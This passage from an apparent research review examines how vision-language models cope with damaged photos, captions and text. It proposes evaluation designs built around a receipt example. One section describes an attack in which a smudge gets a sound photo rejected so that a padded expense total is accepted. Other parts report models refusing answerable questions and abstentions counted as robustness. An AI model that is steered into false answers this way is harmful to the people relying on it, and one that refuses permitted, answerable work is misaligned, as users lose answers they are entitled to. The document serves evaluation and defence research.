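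Researchers who have the clean photograph can restore lost information without inventing any. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) runs a model on clean and damaged versions of a photo, then copies selected internal vectors from the clean run into the damaged one. This shows how many vectors must be replaced to restore the answer, and the layer after which replacing them no longer works. The method is a way to study repair rather than a remedy, since a user with the clean photograph would submit that instead.

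### Whether models discount damaged inputs

When a photograph can't be repaired, a system can rely more on another source. An ideal observer would weigh each source by its reliability, and people do something similar when their senses disagree. Even without special training, some multimodal models rely less on a damaged input, but not consistently.

*Which Source Wins?* (2026) tested six open-weight models on images and texts that contradicted each other, and degraded one source at a time. On arithmetic problems, five of the six shifted away from degraded text more strongly than from degraded images. On questions about charts, all six shifted away from degraded images more strongly. So a developer can't assume that a model that discounts bad text in one task will do so in another.

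*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) combines six levels of blur with six levels of text noise, in which random words replace up to all the words in a passage. As the title indicates, the models take reliability into account but have a bias. Both kinds of damage are visible, however, unlike the error in a caption that belongs to another receipt.

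*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) estimated the size of such biases in models that answer from an image and a retrieved document. A text-to-image weight ratio of 1 would match the ideal observer. Two LLaVA models gave the text too much weight, with ratios of 1.23 and 1.32, while InternVL3 gave it too little, with a ratio of 0.68. All the models were more than 92% accurate on clean inputs, but they abandoned between 35% and 71% of their correct answers when the document was false.

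The study also tested a form of rejection that requires no training, in which the system answers once with the document and once without it, then compares the answers. This method raised accuracy when documents were misleading, but the system answered fewer questions. Falling back on the image alone failed when the image was also badly degraded.

### Confidence as a sign of damage

Confidence-aware fusion gives more weight to the source that produces the more confident prediction. It works only if confidence falls when an input is damaged. Liaqat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multimodal Learning Under Imperfect Data Conditions* that corrupted inputs are harder to detect than missing ones because they appear present but contribute misleading information.

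*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) compared ways of combining predictions from separate classifiers. On a Reddit task with text and tabular data, simple fusion had an error rate of 22.7%, which rose to 45.0% when the text channel failed. Weighting the predictions by confidence also gave 45.0%, because the failed channel still produced high-confidence predictions. A rule based on each channel's estimated competence lowered the error to 30.9%, close to the 29.4% achieved by always choosing the best single channel. But the rule raised the error on clean inputs to 25.4%, and on another dataset it did no better than simple fusion when the text failed.

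These were small classifiers, but multimodal language models have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues asked four models to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. When text, video and audio were all damaged, the share of wrong answers given with high confidence rose from 17.1% to 31.5%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 5.8 to 10.5 percentage points. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) combines stated confidence with the probabilities of the model's output tokens and finds that agreement between the two is a useful signal. It also recommends monitoring whether the combined score remains accurate when conditions change, as they do when inputs are damaged.

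Training can make confidence more useful. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) adds a penalty when the combined prediction is less confident than the prediction from a single source. Suppose corrupted audio leads to a wrong prediction with 95% confidence, clear video supports the right one, and the combined prediction is correct with 60% confidence. The penalty is based on the 35-percentage-point difference. Training can reduce the penalty by making the audio network less confident or the correct combined prediction more confident.

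*Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) estimates each source's credibility from all of the inputs together, so a source's weight can vary with the situation. Its training data includes labels for which inputs are corrupted. Developers can create such labels for synthetic damage, but they may not anticipate every kind of damage to a user's photograph. Both methods combine separate predictors for each modality, so neither result shows that the approach works inside a model that writes free text.

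### When switching sources pays

Even a fairly good damage detector can make a system worse. Suppose 20% of images are damaged. A model that uses the image is right 90% of the time when it is sound and 25% of the time when it is damaged. A model that uses the text is right 70% of the time. Always trusting the image gives

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 77%

Suppose the system now has a detector that catches 80% of damaged images but wrongly flags 10% of undamaged ones. The system uses the text whenever the detector flags the image. The four cases contribute as follows.

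| Image | Detector | Share of cases | Accuracy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Not flagged | 72% | 90% | 64.8% |
| Sound | Flagged | 8% | 70% | 5.6% |
| Damaged | Flagged | 16% | 70% | 11.2% |
| Damaged | Not flagged | 4% | 25% | 1.0% |

The total is 82.6%, an improvement of 5.6 points. In general, if d is the share of damaged images, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of sound images that it wrongly flags, switching changes accuracy by

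d × c × (0.70 − 0.25) − (1 − d) × f × (0.90 − 0.70)

The first term is the gain from switching away from damaged images, and the second is the loss from switching away from sound ones. If only 2% of images are damaged, the same detector lowers accuracy from 88.7% to 87.5%. Switching then improves accuracy only if the rate of false flags stays below about 3.7%. At the original 10% rate, it improves accuracy only if more than about 5% of images are damaged. A detector tuned on a benchmark in which half the images are damaged could therefore lower accuracy in an app whose users mostly take good photographs.

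The formula also shows why confidence is useless as a detector if it leads a system to flag sound and damaged images equally often. In that case c equals f, and switching in this example lowers accuracy even when 20% of images are damaged.

The calculation assumes that the text is equally reliable whether or not the image is damaged. That is plausible for a caption from a separate source but wrong for text that a recognition program extracted from the same photograph, since glare would damage both. If the text were right only 25% of the time on damaged images, switching to it would gain nothing on those images and would still lose 1.6 points on undamaged ones.

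A system can also abstain when the detector flags an image. In the original example, it would then answer 76% of the questions with 86.6% accuracy, whereas switching answers all of them with 82.6% accuracy.

### Getting a sound input rejected

An attacker can exploit a system that switches between sources. Suppose a clear photograph shows a total of 36, and someone padding an expense claim attaches a caption that gives it as 86. A system that relies on the photograph answers 36. If the attacker makes the detector flag the photograph, perhaps with a smudge in an empty corner, the system switches to the caption and answers 86 without the model misreading a digit.

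Older work suggests that a mechanism for weighting sources can itself be attacked. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) tested a gated network on videos of kitchen activities. One attack on the sound lowered its accuracy on one set of labels from 57.1% to 16.3%, even though the pictures and motion data were intact. Under a different attack on the sound, accuracy fell only from 60.9% to 55.6%, so a defence of this kind can look effective if it is tested only against weaker attacks.

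Abstaining limits what an attacker can achieve, since a flagged photograph produces no answer instead of a false one. But blocking an answer can itself be an attack, for example on a system that checks medicine labels. *Playing it Safe* (2019) proposed a definition of adversarial robustness that penalises a classifier for abstaining on natural inputs but not on attacked ones. Under that definition, a system that refused every attacked photograph would count as fully robust to attack, even if all the photographs were still legible.

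## What an adequate evaluation would have to measure

Researchers do not yet know whether defences against attacks help when damage hides the answer, because they have tested models on inputs with covered regions mainly without such defences. To find out, evaluators would have to test the same models with and without these defences, under every relevant condition and on clean inputs.

### What to vary

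The gaps in existing tests suggest seven factors. The table gives examples for the receipt.

| Factor | Examples |
|---|---|
| Damaged input | Photograph, typed question, caption |
| Place | Over the total, over a price, on a blank margin |
| Amount | 1%, 2% or 10% of the image |
| Pattern | Covered patch, blur, misread characters, text from another receipt |
| Evidence needed for the answer | Damaged or intact |
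| Another source of that evidence | Present or absent |
| Origin | Chance, or an attacker's choice |

Benchmarks of damaged images already vary the pattern and amount of damage thoroughly. They rarely control whether the damage affects the evidence needed for the answer and whether another input still supplies that evidence, although these two factors determine the right response. Evaluators can test both with photos of one receipt partly covered by a thumb of fixed size, by placing the thumb over the needed text or elsewhere and by including or omitting that text in another input.

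| Position of the thumb | A caption also gives the total | Nothing else gives the total |
|---|---|---|
| On a blank margin | Answer | Answer |
| Over the total | Answer from the caption | Abstain |

If a model does worse with the thumb on the margin than with no thumb at all, the mere presence of a foreign object disturbs it. If it reads the total when the thumb is on the margin but fails when only the caption gives the total, it can't switch sources. If it states a total that appears nowhere in its inputs, it is guessing. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* tests each question with every combination of intact and replaced inputs, but it always replaces an input completely.

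The test also needs clear photographs paired with captions from other receipts. Without them, a model that always copied the caption would appear to be very good at switching sources.

A fair comparison of defences changes one thing at a time. The systems should share a language model, trained in the same way with each encoder. One encoder should be ordinary CLIP, a second should be attack-trained, and a third should have the same additional training as the second, on the same images but without attacks. The third is necessary because Malik and colleagues found that training on ImageNet without attacks also ruined LLaVA's reading. Evaluators should also publish the scores in each condition, not just the percentage falls.

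To simulate accidental damage, evaluators can place the thumb at random. An attacker would search for the most harmful position, choose which input to damage, or optimise the pixels inside the patch. The test should report both the average over random positions and the worst result the attacker found. It should also include a faint attack on the whole image, at a budget such as 4/255, to confirm that the defence works against the kind of attack it was built for.

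### Two objections to accuracy

Most corruption tests use multiple-choice questions and report accuracy. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, object that many questions reveal little about robustness and that accuracy records only the final choice. The probability a model assigns to the right answer can drop from 90% to 55% without changing its accuracy, because it still chooses that answer.

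They built BENCH-C to deal with the first problem. They took 4,000 questions from six benchmarks, applied 19 kinds of image damage at five severities, and recorded the answers of three small models. They kept the 1,750 questions on which every model's answers varied with severity, then narrowed these to 849 by favouring large variation and diverse content.

This selection makes differences between models easier to see, but it is less suited to testing partial corruption. When another part of the input still gives the answer, a resilient model should answer the same way at every severity, but the filter discards any question that even one of the three small models answers this consistently. Sui and colleagues also caution that their set doesn't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

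For the second problem, they propose the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS). Let p be the probability that the model gives to its chosen option. Define C as 1 − p if the choice is right and p if it is wrong, so that C is small for confident correct answers and large for confident errors. Let S measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, from 0 if one option has all of it to 1 if all options are equal. ΔC and ΔS are the changes from the clean image to the damaged one. Then

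RAS = −ΔC − max(0, ΔC) × max(0, −ΔS) − max(0, ΔS) × max(0, −ΔC)

The first product adds a penalty when C gets worse and the model also becomes more certain. The second reduces the credit for an improvement in C when the model also becomes less certain. In the example above, C worsens from 0.10 to 0.45 and the probability becomes more spread out, so neither product applies and the score is −0.35.

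Across 13 open models, 39.9% of the answers were right on both the clean and the damaged image, and 43.2% were wrong on both. Damage turned 12.0% from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Average accuracy therefore fell by about seven points, because the newly correct answers offset some of the new errors. Falcon2 lost the least accuracy, 4.0 points, while mPLUG-Owl3 had the best RAS, −0.049. Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate on clean images but lost the most accuracy and had the worst RAS.

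RAS adds little to accuracy as a summary of a model. Across the 13 models, average RAS and average accuracy loss correlate at about 0.97. Answers that changed between right and wrong account for about four fifths of the overall average RAS. Separate counts of new errors and corrections seem more useful, and any benchmark could publish them.

RAS can also reward misplaced confidence. Imagine two models that answered a set of clean questions correctly with 90% confidence. After damage, both are right 60% of the time. One still reports 90% confidence, and the other lowers its confidence to 60%, which matches its accuracy. The first has an average RAS of

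0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−0.8) = −0.32

and the second has

0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.38

so the overconfident model wins. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and correctness, gives 0.33 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so it prefers the honest one. This matters for partial corruption because a system can only decide sensibly when to abstain if its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

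### Questions that a model should and shouldn't answer

Multiple-choice tests without an option to abstain also can't show whether a model recognises an unanswerable question. A test made up entirely of unanswerable questions, however, gives full marks to a model that refuses everything. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds in a benchmark of more than 41,000 image-question pairs.

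Its unanswerable questions fall into five categories: an unclear image or question, a false assumption in the question, missing spatial or physical information, an unclear symbol or rule, and a need for background that the image doesn't give. Each answerable question contains one of three distractions: a false premise that doesn't affect the answer, an additional part that nobody could answer, or a description of the wrong scene. "What is the total, and what was the waiter's name?" would be an example of the second, and a good response gives the total and says that the name isn't there.

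Zhu and colleagues measure how often models refuse the unanswerable questions and how often they answer the others correctly. Three language models that played no other part in the study also grade the reasoning. On 2,000 responses, these judges agreed with people about 97% of the time on whether a model had correctly refused and 89% of the time on the quality of its reasoning.

The table shows some of the results, in per cent, for questions without answer options. The last column shows how often the models refused to answer when they received the question without its image.

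| Model | Refused: unclear image or question | Refused: missing spatial or physical information | Correct: false premise | Correct: partly answerable | Refused: no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 78 | 34 | 74 | 58 | 92 |
| o1 | 78 | 36 | 80 | 52 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 16 | 80 | 52 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 14 | 90 | 68 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 22 | 64 | 18 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 22 | 26 | 62 |

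Qwen3.5-122B would look best in a test with only answerable questions, while o1 and Gemma-4-26B would look best in one with only unanswerable questions. The category on spatial and physical information is the closest to a photo in which a thumb covers the total, since it includes questions whose answers are hidden behind an object or outside the frame. None of the 18 models refused more than 36% of the questions in this category.

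The result for Claude Opus 4.6 looks suspicious. It answered fewer of the false-premise questions correctly than LLaVA-1.5-7B, a far weaker model that got 28% right, and it seldom refused the unanswerable questions. A fault in the prompts or the scoring could produce this pattern. The differences between models are also imprecise. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests each comes from about 50 responses. A rate near 50% would then have a standard error of about seven percentage points.

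The form of the question strongly affected how often Qwen3-VL-8B refused to answer. When spatial or physical information was missing, it refused 8% of yes-or-no questions, 22% of open questions and 70% of multiple-choice questions. An evaluation should therefore use the form people use in practice, which for a receipt is an open question.

Zhu and colleagues ran the models without images to test whether the wording alone reveals which questions are unanswerable. They suggest that high refusal rates may reflect such cues or simply cautious models. But a model is right to refuse a question about an image it hasn't received, so Gemma's 92% refusal rate could also reflect good judgement. Comparing how often models refuse answerable and unanswerable questions without images would separate these explanations. If a model refused the unanswerable ones much more often, the wording would be revealing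 which they are.

They also measured the side effects of teaching models to refuse. Fine-tuning on example answers raised the graded quality of refusals in all three models they tried, for instance from 14.5 to 27.0 for Qwen3-VL-2B, but lowered accuracy on MMStar, a general set of questions about images, by 3.7 to 5.2 points. Training on preferences between pairs of answers lowered MMStar accuracy by only 1.7 to 2.4 points but improved refusals less. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a prompt that told the model to refuse when necessary improved its handling of unanswerable questions but made it worse on answerable ones.

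MMOOC separates answerable from unanswerable questions, as a test of partial corruption must, but it mostly lacks damaged inputs. Many of its questions are unanswerable because of their wording, so they differ from the answerable ones in other ways too. By contrast, moving a thumb from the margin of a photographed document to its total changes what is visible without changing the question.

### The price of a wrong answer

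Once a model can abstain, accuracy isn't enough to choose between systems. Suppose a test has 100 damaged receipts, 60 still answerable and 40 not. Model A always answers. Model B abstains on 10 of the answerable receipts and 35 of the unanswerable ones.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 46 |
| Wrong | 40 | 9 |
| Abstained | 0 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 46% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 37 |

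Accuracy ranks A higher because it counts an abstention as an error. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, B scores 37 and A scores 20. If each wrong answer cancels c right answers, A scores 60 − 40c and B scores 46 − 9c, so B is better whenever c is above about 0.45.

The right value of c, the penalty for a wrong answer, depends on the use. Someone sorting holiday photographs may hardly care about an error, while someone checking a medicine label may consider one wrong name worse than 20 requests for another photograph. Evaluators should publish their value of c before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer whose model rarely declines to answer could choose a low value, a developer whose model often declines could choose a high one, and both could claim to have the better model.

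The prompt should also state the penalty c for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering gains q − c(1 − q) on average, so it should answer only when q is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 90% for c = 9. Without this information, a model may abstain at the wrong point simply because the evaluators didn't specify the penalty.

The mix of receipts matters as much as the value of c. If only 10 of the 100 were unanswerable, and each model kept the same rates on each kind, A would get 90 right and 10 wrong. B would get 69 right and about 7 wrong, and would be better only if c were above about 7.6. An evaluation should publish results for answerable and unanswerable items separately, so that users can combine them for the mix they expect.

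### How large a difference has to be

Saxena and colleagues call a mild form of damage benign if it lowers accuracy by no more than one point. On MMBench, between 27 and 38 of the 42 mild settings passed, depending on the model. The test used 869 questions, and for a model that answers 90% correctly the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 869) = 0.010

or about one point. If the clean and damaged tests had used different questions, a one-point difference could easily be chance.

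Because the model answers the same questions with clean and damaged inputs, a paired test can reveal more than the two accuracies alone. It considers only the questions where the model was right once and wrong once, and compares the number of changes in each direction. Suppose damage turns 10 answers from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, lowering accuracy by 0.9 points. If damage had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. If 43 answers went from right to wrong and 35 the other way, accuracy would also fall by 0.9 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven roughly 40% of the time. The same drop is fairly good evidence of harm in the first case and almost none in the second. Readers can't distinguish the two cases if a benchmark publishes only the accuracies.

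Failing to detect harm doesn't prove that damage to the input is harmless. If 5% of the answers switch between right and wrong, in equal numbers each way, the measured drop in accuracy is zero, but with 869 questions the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 1,900 questions.

Paired counts also help explain why mild damage sometimes seems to improve accuracy. Sui and colleagues list 28 combinations of model and damage in which this happened, and argue that the gains may not be real because the average RAS was negative in every one. The counts support this more directly. In the largest gain, for Falcon2 under a mild change of brightness, 40 of 849 answers became right and 29 became wrong. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. None of the 28 gains is significant at the 5% level,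 even before adjusting for their selection as the favourable cases among 247 combinations.

Picking the worst case has a similar problem. Saxena and colleagues report each model's largest drop over 133 settings. That figure is biased upwards because chance probably contributed to the largest measured drop. Suppose that no setting affected expected accuracy, 5% of the answers changed at random in each, and the errors were independent. With 869 questions, the largest of 133 drops would average about two points. With 532 questions and 20% of answers changing, it would average about five. The largest published drop on MMMU-Pro for each of the two Molmo2 models is 5.6 points, so chance could have contributed a good deal to it, but chance can't explain drops of 30 points on MMBench. Evaluators can avoid the bias by using half of the questions to find the worst setting and the other half to measure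 the drop there.

The margin of error depends mostly on the number of separate questions, so making more versions of each image doesn't solve the problem of small samples. BENCH-C has 80,655 damaged images, but they come from 849 questions, and a model that answers one version of a question correctly will probably answer the others correctly too.

### Whether an item is still answerable

All of these scores assume that the evaluators know which damaged items a model could still answer. When part of an image is covered, they can check this by printing two receipts that differ only in the total, photographing each in the same position, and pasting the same opaque patch over both totals. A question about the total is unanswerable if the two patched images match pixel for pixel and the other inputs are identical. This check works best with digital patches, because two separate photographs with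 a real thumb over the total would differ slightly in light.

Blur needs a different check, because it can leave traces of a digit. The natural solution is to ask people who have not seen the clean version to read the blurred one, since anyone who knows that the total is 36 will probably see 36 in the blur. Several people should examine each item and be allowed to enlarge it, and the evaluators should record how many answered correctly and how many said they couldn't tell.

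The annotators of the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* followed a procedure of this kind for conflicting inputs. Two people identified what each input showed on its own, then picked the answer with the most support or chose to abstain, and a third person settled disagreements. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o, o1 and o3 judge whether each generated question was answerable, kept only the questions on which all three agreed, and then had people review them. Requiring agreement removes mistakes, but it also removes borderline cases, where the decision to abstain is hardest. These three models are also among the 18 that Zhu and colleagues test, so the selection may favour them.

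Human scores on the damaged items are also a useful baseline. If people read 95% of the totals through a smear of grease and a model reads 60%, most of the model's errors were avoidable. If people read only 62%, the model is doing about as well as could be expected. A model may still correctly answer an item that every person gave up on, because software can stretch the contrast of a faded receipt until invisible print becomes legible. Evaluators should check such answers against the original before counting them as lucky guesses.

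### Testing the damage detector

If a system detects damage and then switches sources or abstains, evaluators should also measure the share of damaged inputs it catches and the share of sound inputs it wrongly flags. They should measure both on kinds of damage that the developers didn't use in training, since a detector trained on grey squares may have learned to find only grey squares. They should then calculate how both shares affect accuracy at several rates of damage.

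The evaluation should also let an attacker study the detector. Testing old attacks against a new detector shows only that it stops attackers who don't know about it. Adding random noise to images looked effective in Malik and colleagues' tests until the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows the detector could try to change the answer without triggering it, for example with a patch that looks like ordinary print, or could try to get a legible photograph rejected. The evaluation should count any refusal of a legible photograph as a failure, whether or not an attacker caused it.

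### A smaller test

The full design is probably too big to run. Three damaged inputs, three places, three amounts, four patterns and two levels of each of the other three factors make 864 combinations, although some are impossible. With 500 receipts and six systems, that would be about 2.6 million answers. A defence that needs 100 noisy copies of every input would multiply its share of the work by 100. Developers would have replaced most of the models before the evaluation was finished.

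There is no neutral way to combine results from many conditions into one score. Weighting each condition by how often it occurs would give obstructions almost no weight, since they were rare in the VizWiz photographs. Weighting by harm requires someone to decide how much worse it is to get the name of a medicine wrong than a brand of soup. With equal weights, the score would depend on how the conditions are divided, and splitting blur into five kinds would give it five times the influence.

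A much smaller test could keep the essential comparisons. It might use 400 receipts printed without individual prices, so that only a caption can replace a covered total. Each receipt would appear in six versions:

| Photograph | Caption | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Answer |
| Patch on the margin | None | Answer |
| Patch over the total | Gives the correct total | Answer |
| Patch over the total | None | Abstain |
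| Clean | From another receipt, with its details | Answer from the photograph, or point out the conflict |
| Attacked at 4/255 | None | Answer |

Three systems with the same language model would be enough to start with: one with ordinary CLIP, one with an attack-trained encoder, and one whose encoder had the same extra training without attacks. Together they would produce 7,200 answers. Every receipt serves as its own control. The evaluators can publish all six results for each system instead of a weighted average.

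If answers changed between right and wrong on 10% of the receipts, the margin of error for a comparison would be about three points. That would be enough to detect a loss as large as the 12 points LLaVA lost in reading text with FARE-4, but not to show that damage lowers accuracy by less than one point. The test also leaves out blur, misspelt questions, sound, and patches that an attacker has designed. Evaluators could add these one at a time, starting with a patch that shows a false total in matching print, since neither a blank patch nor a faint attack on the whole image tests for that.
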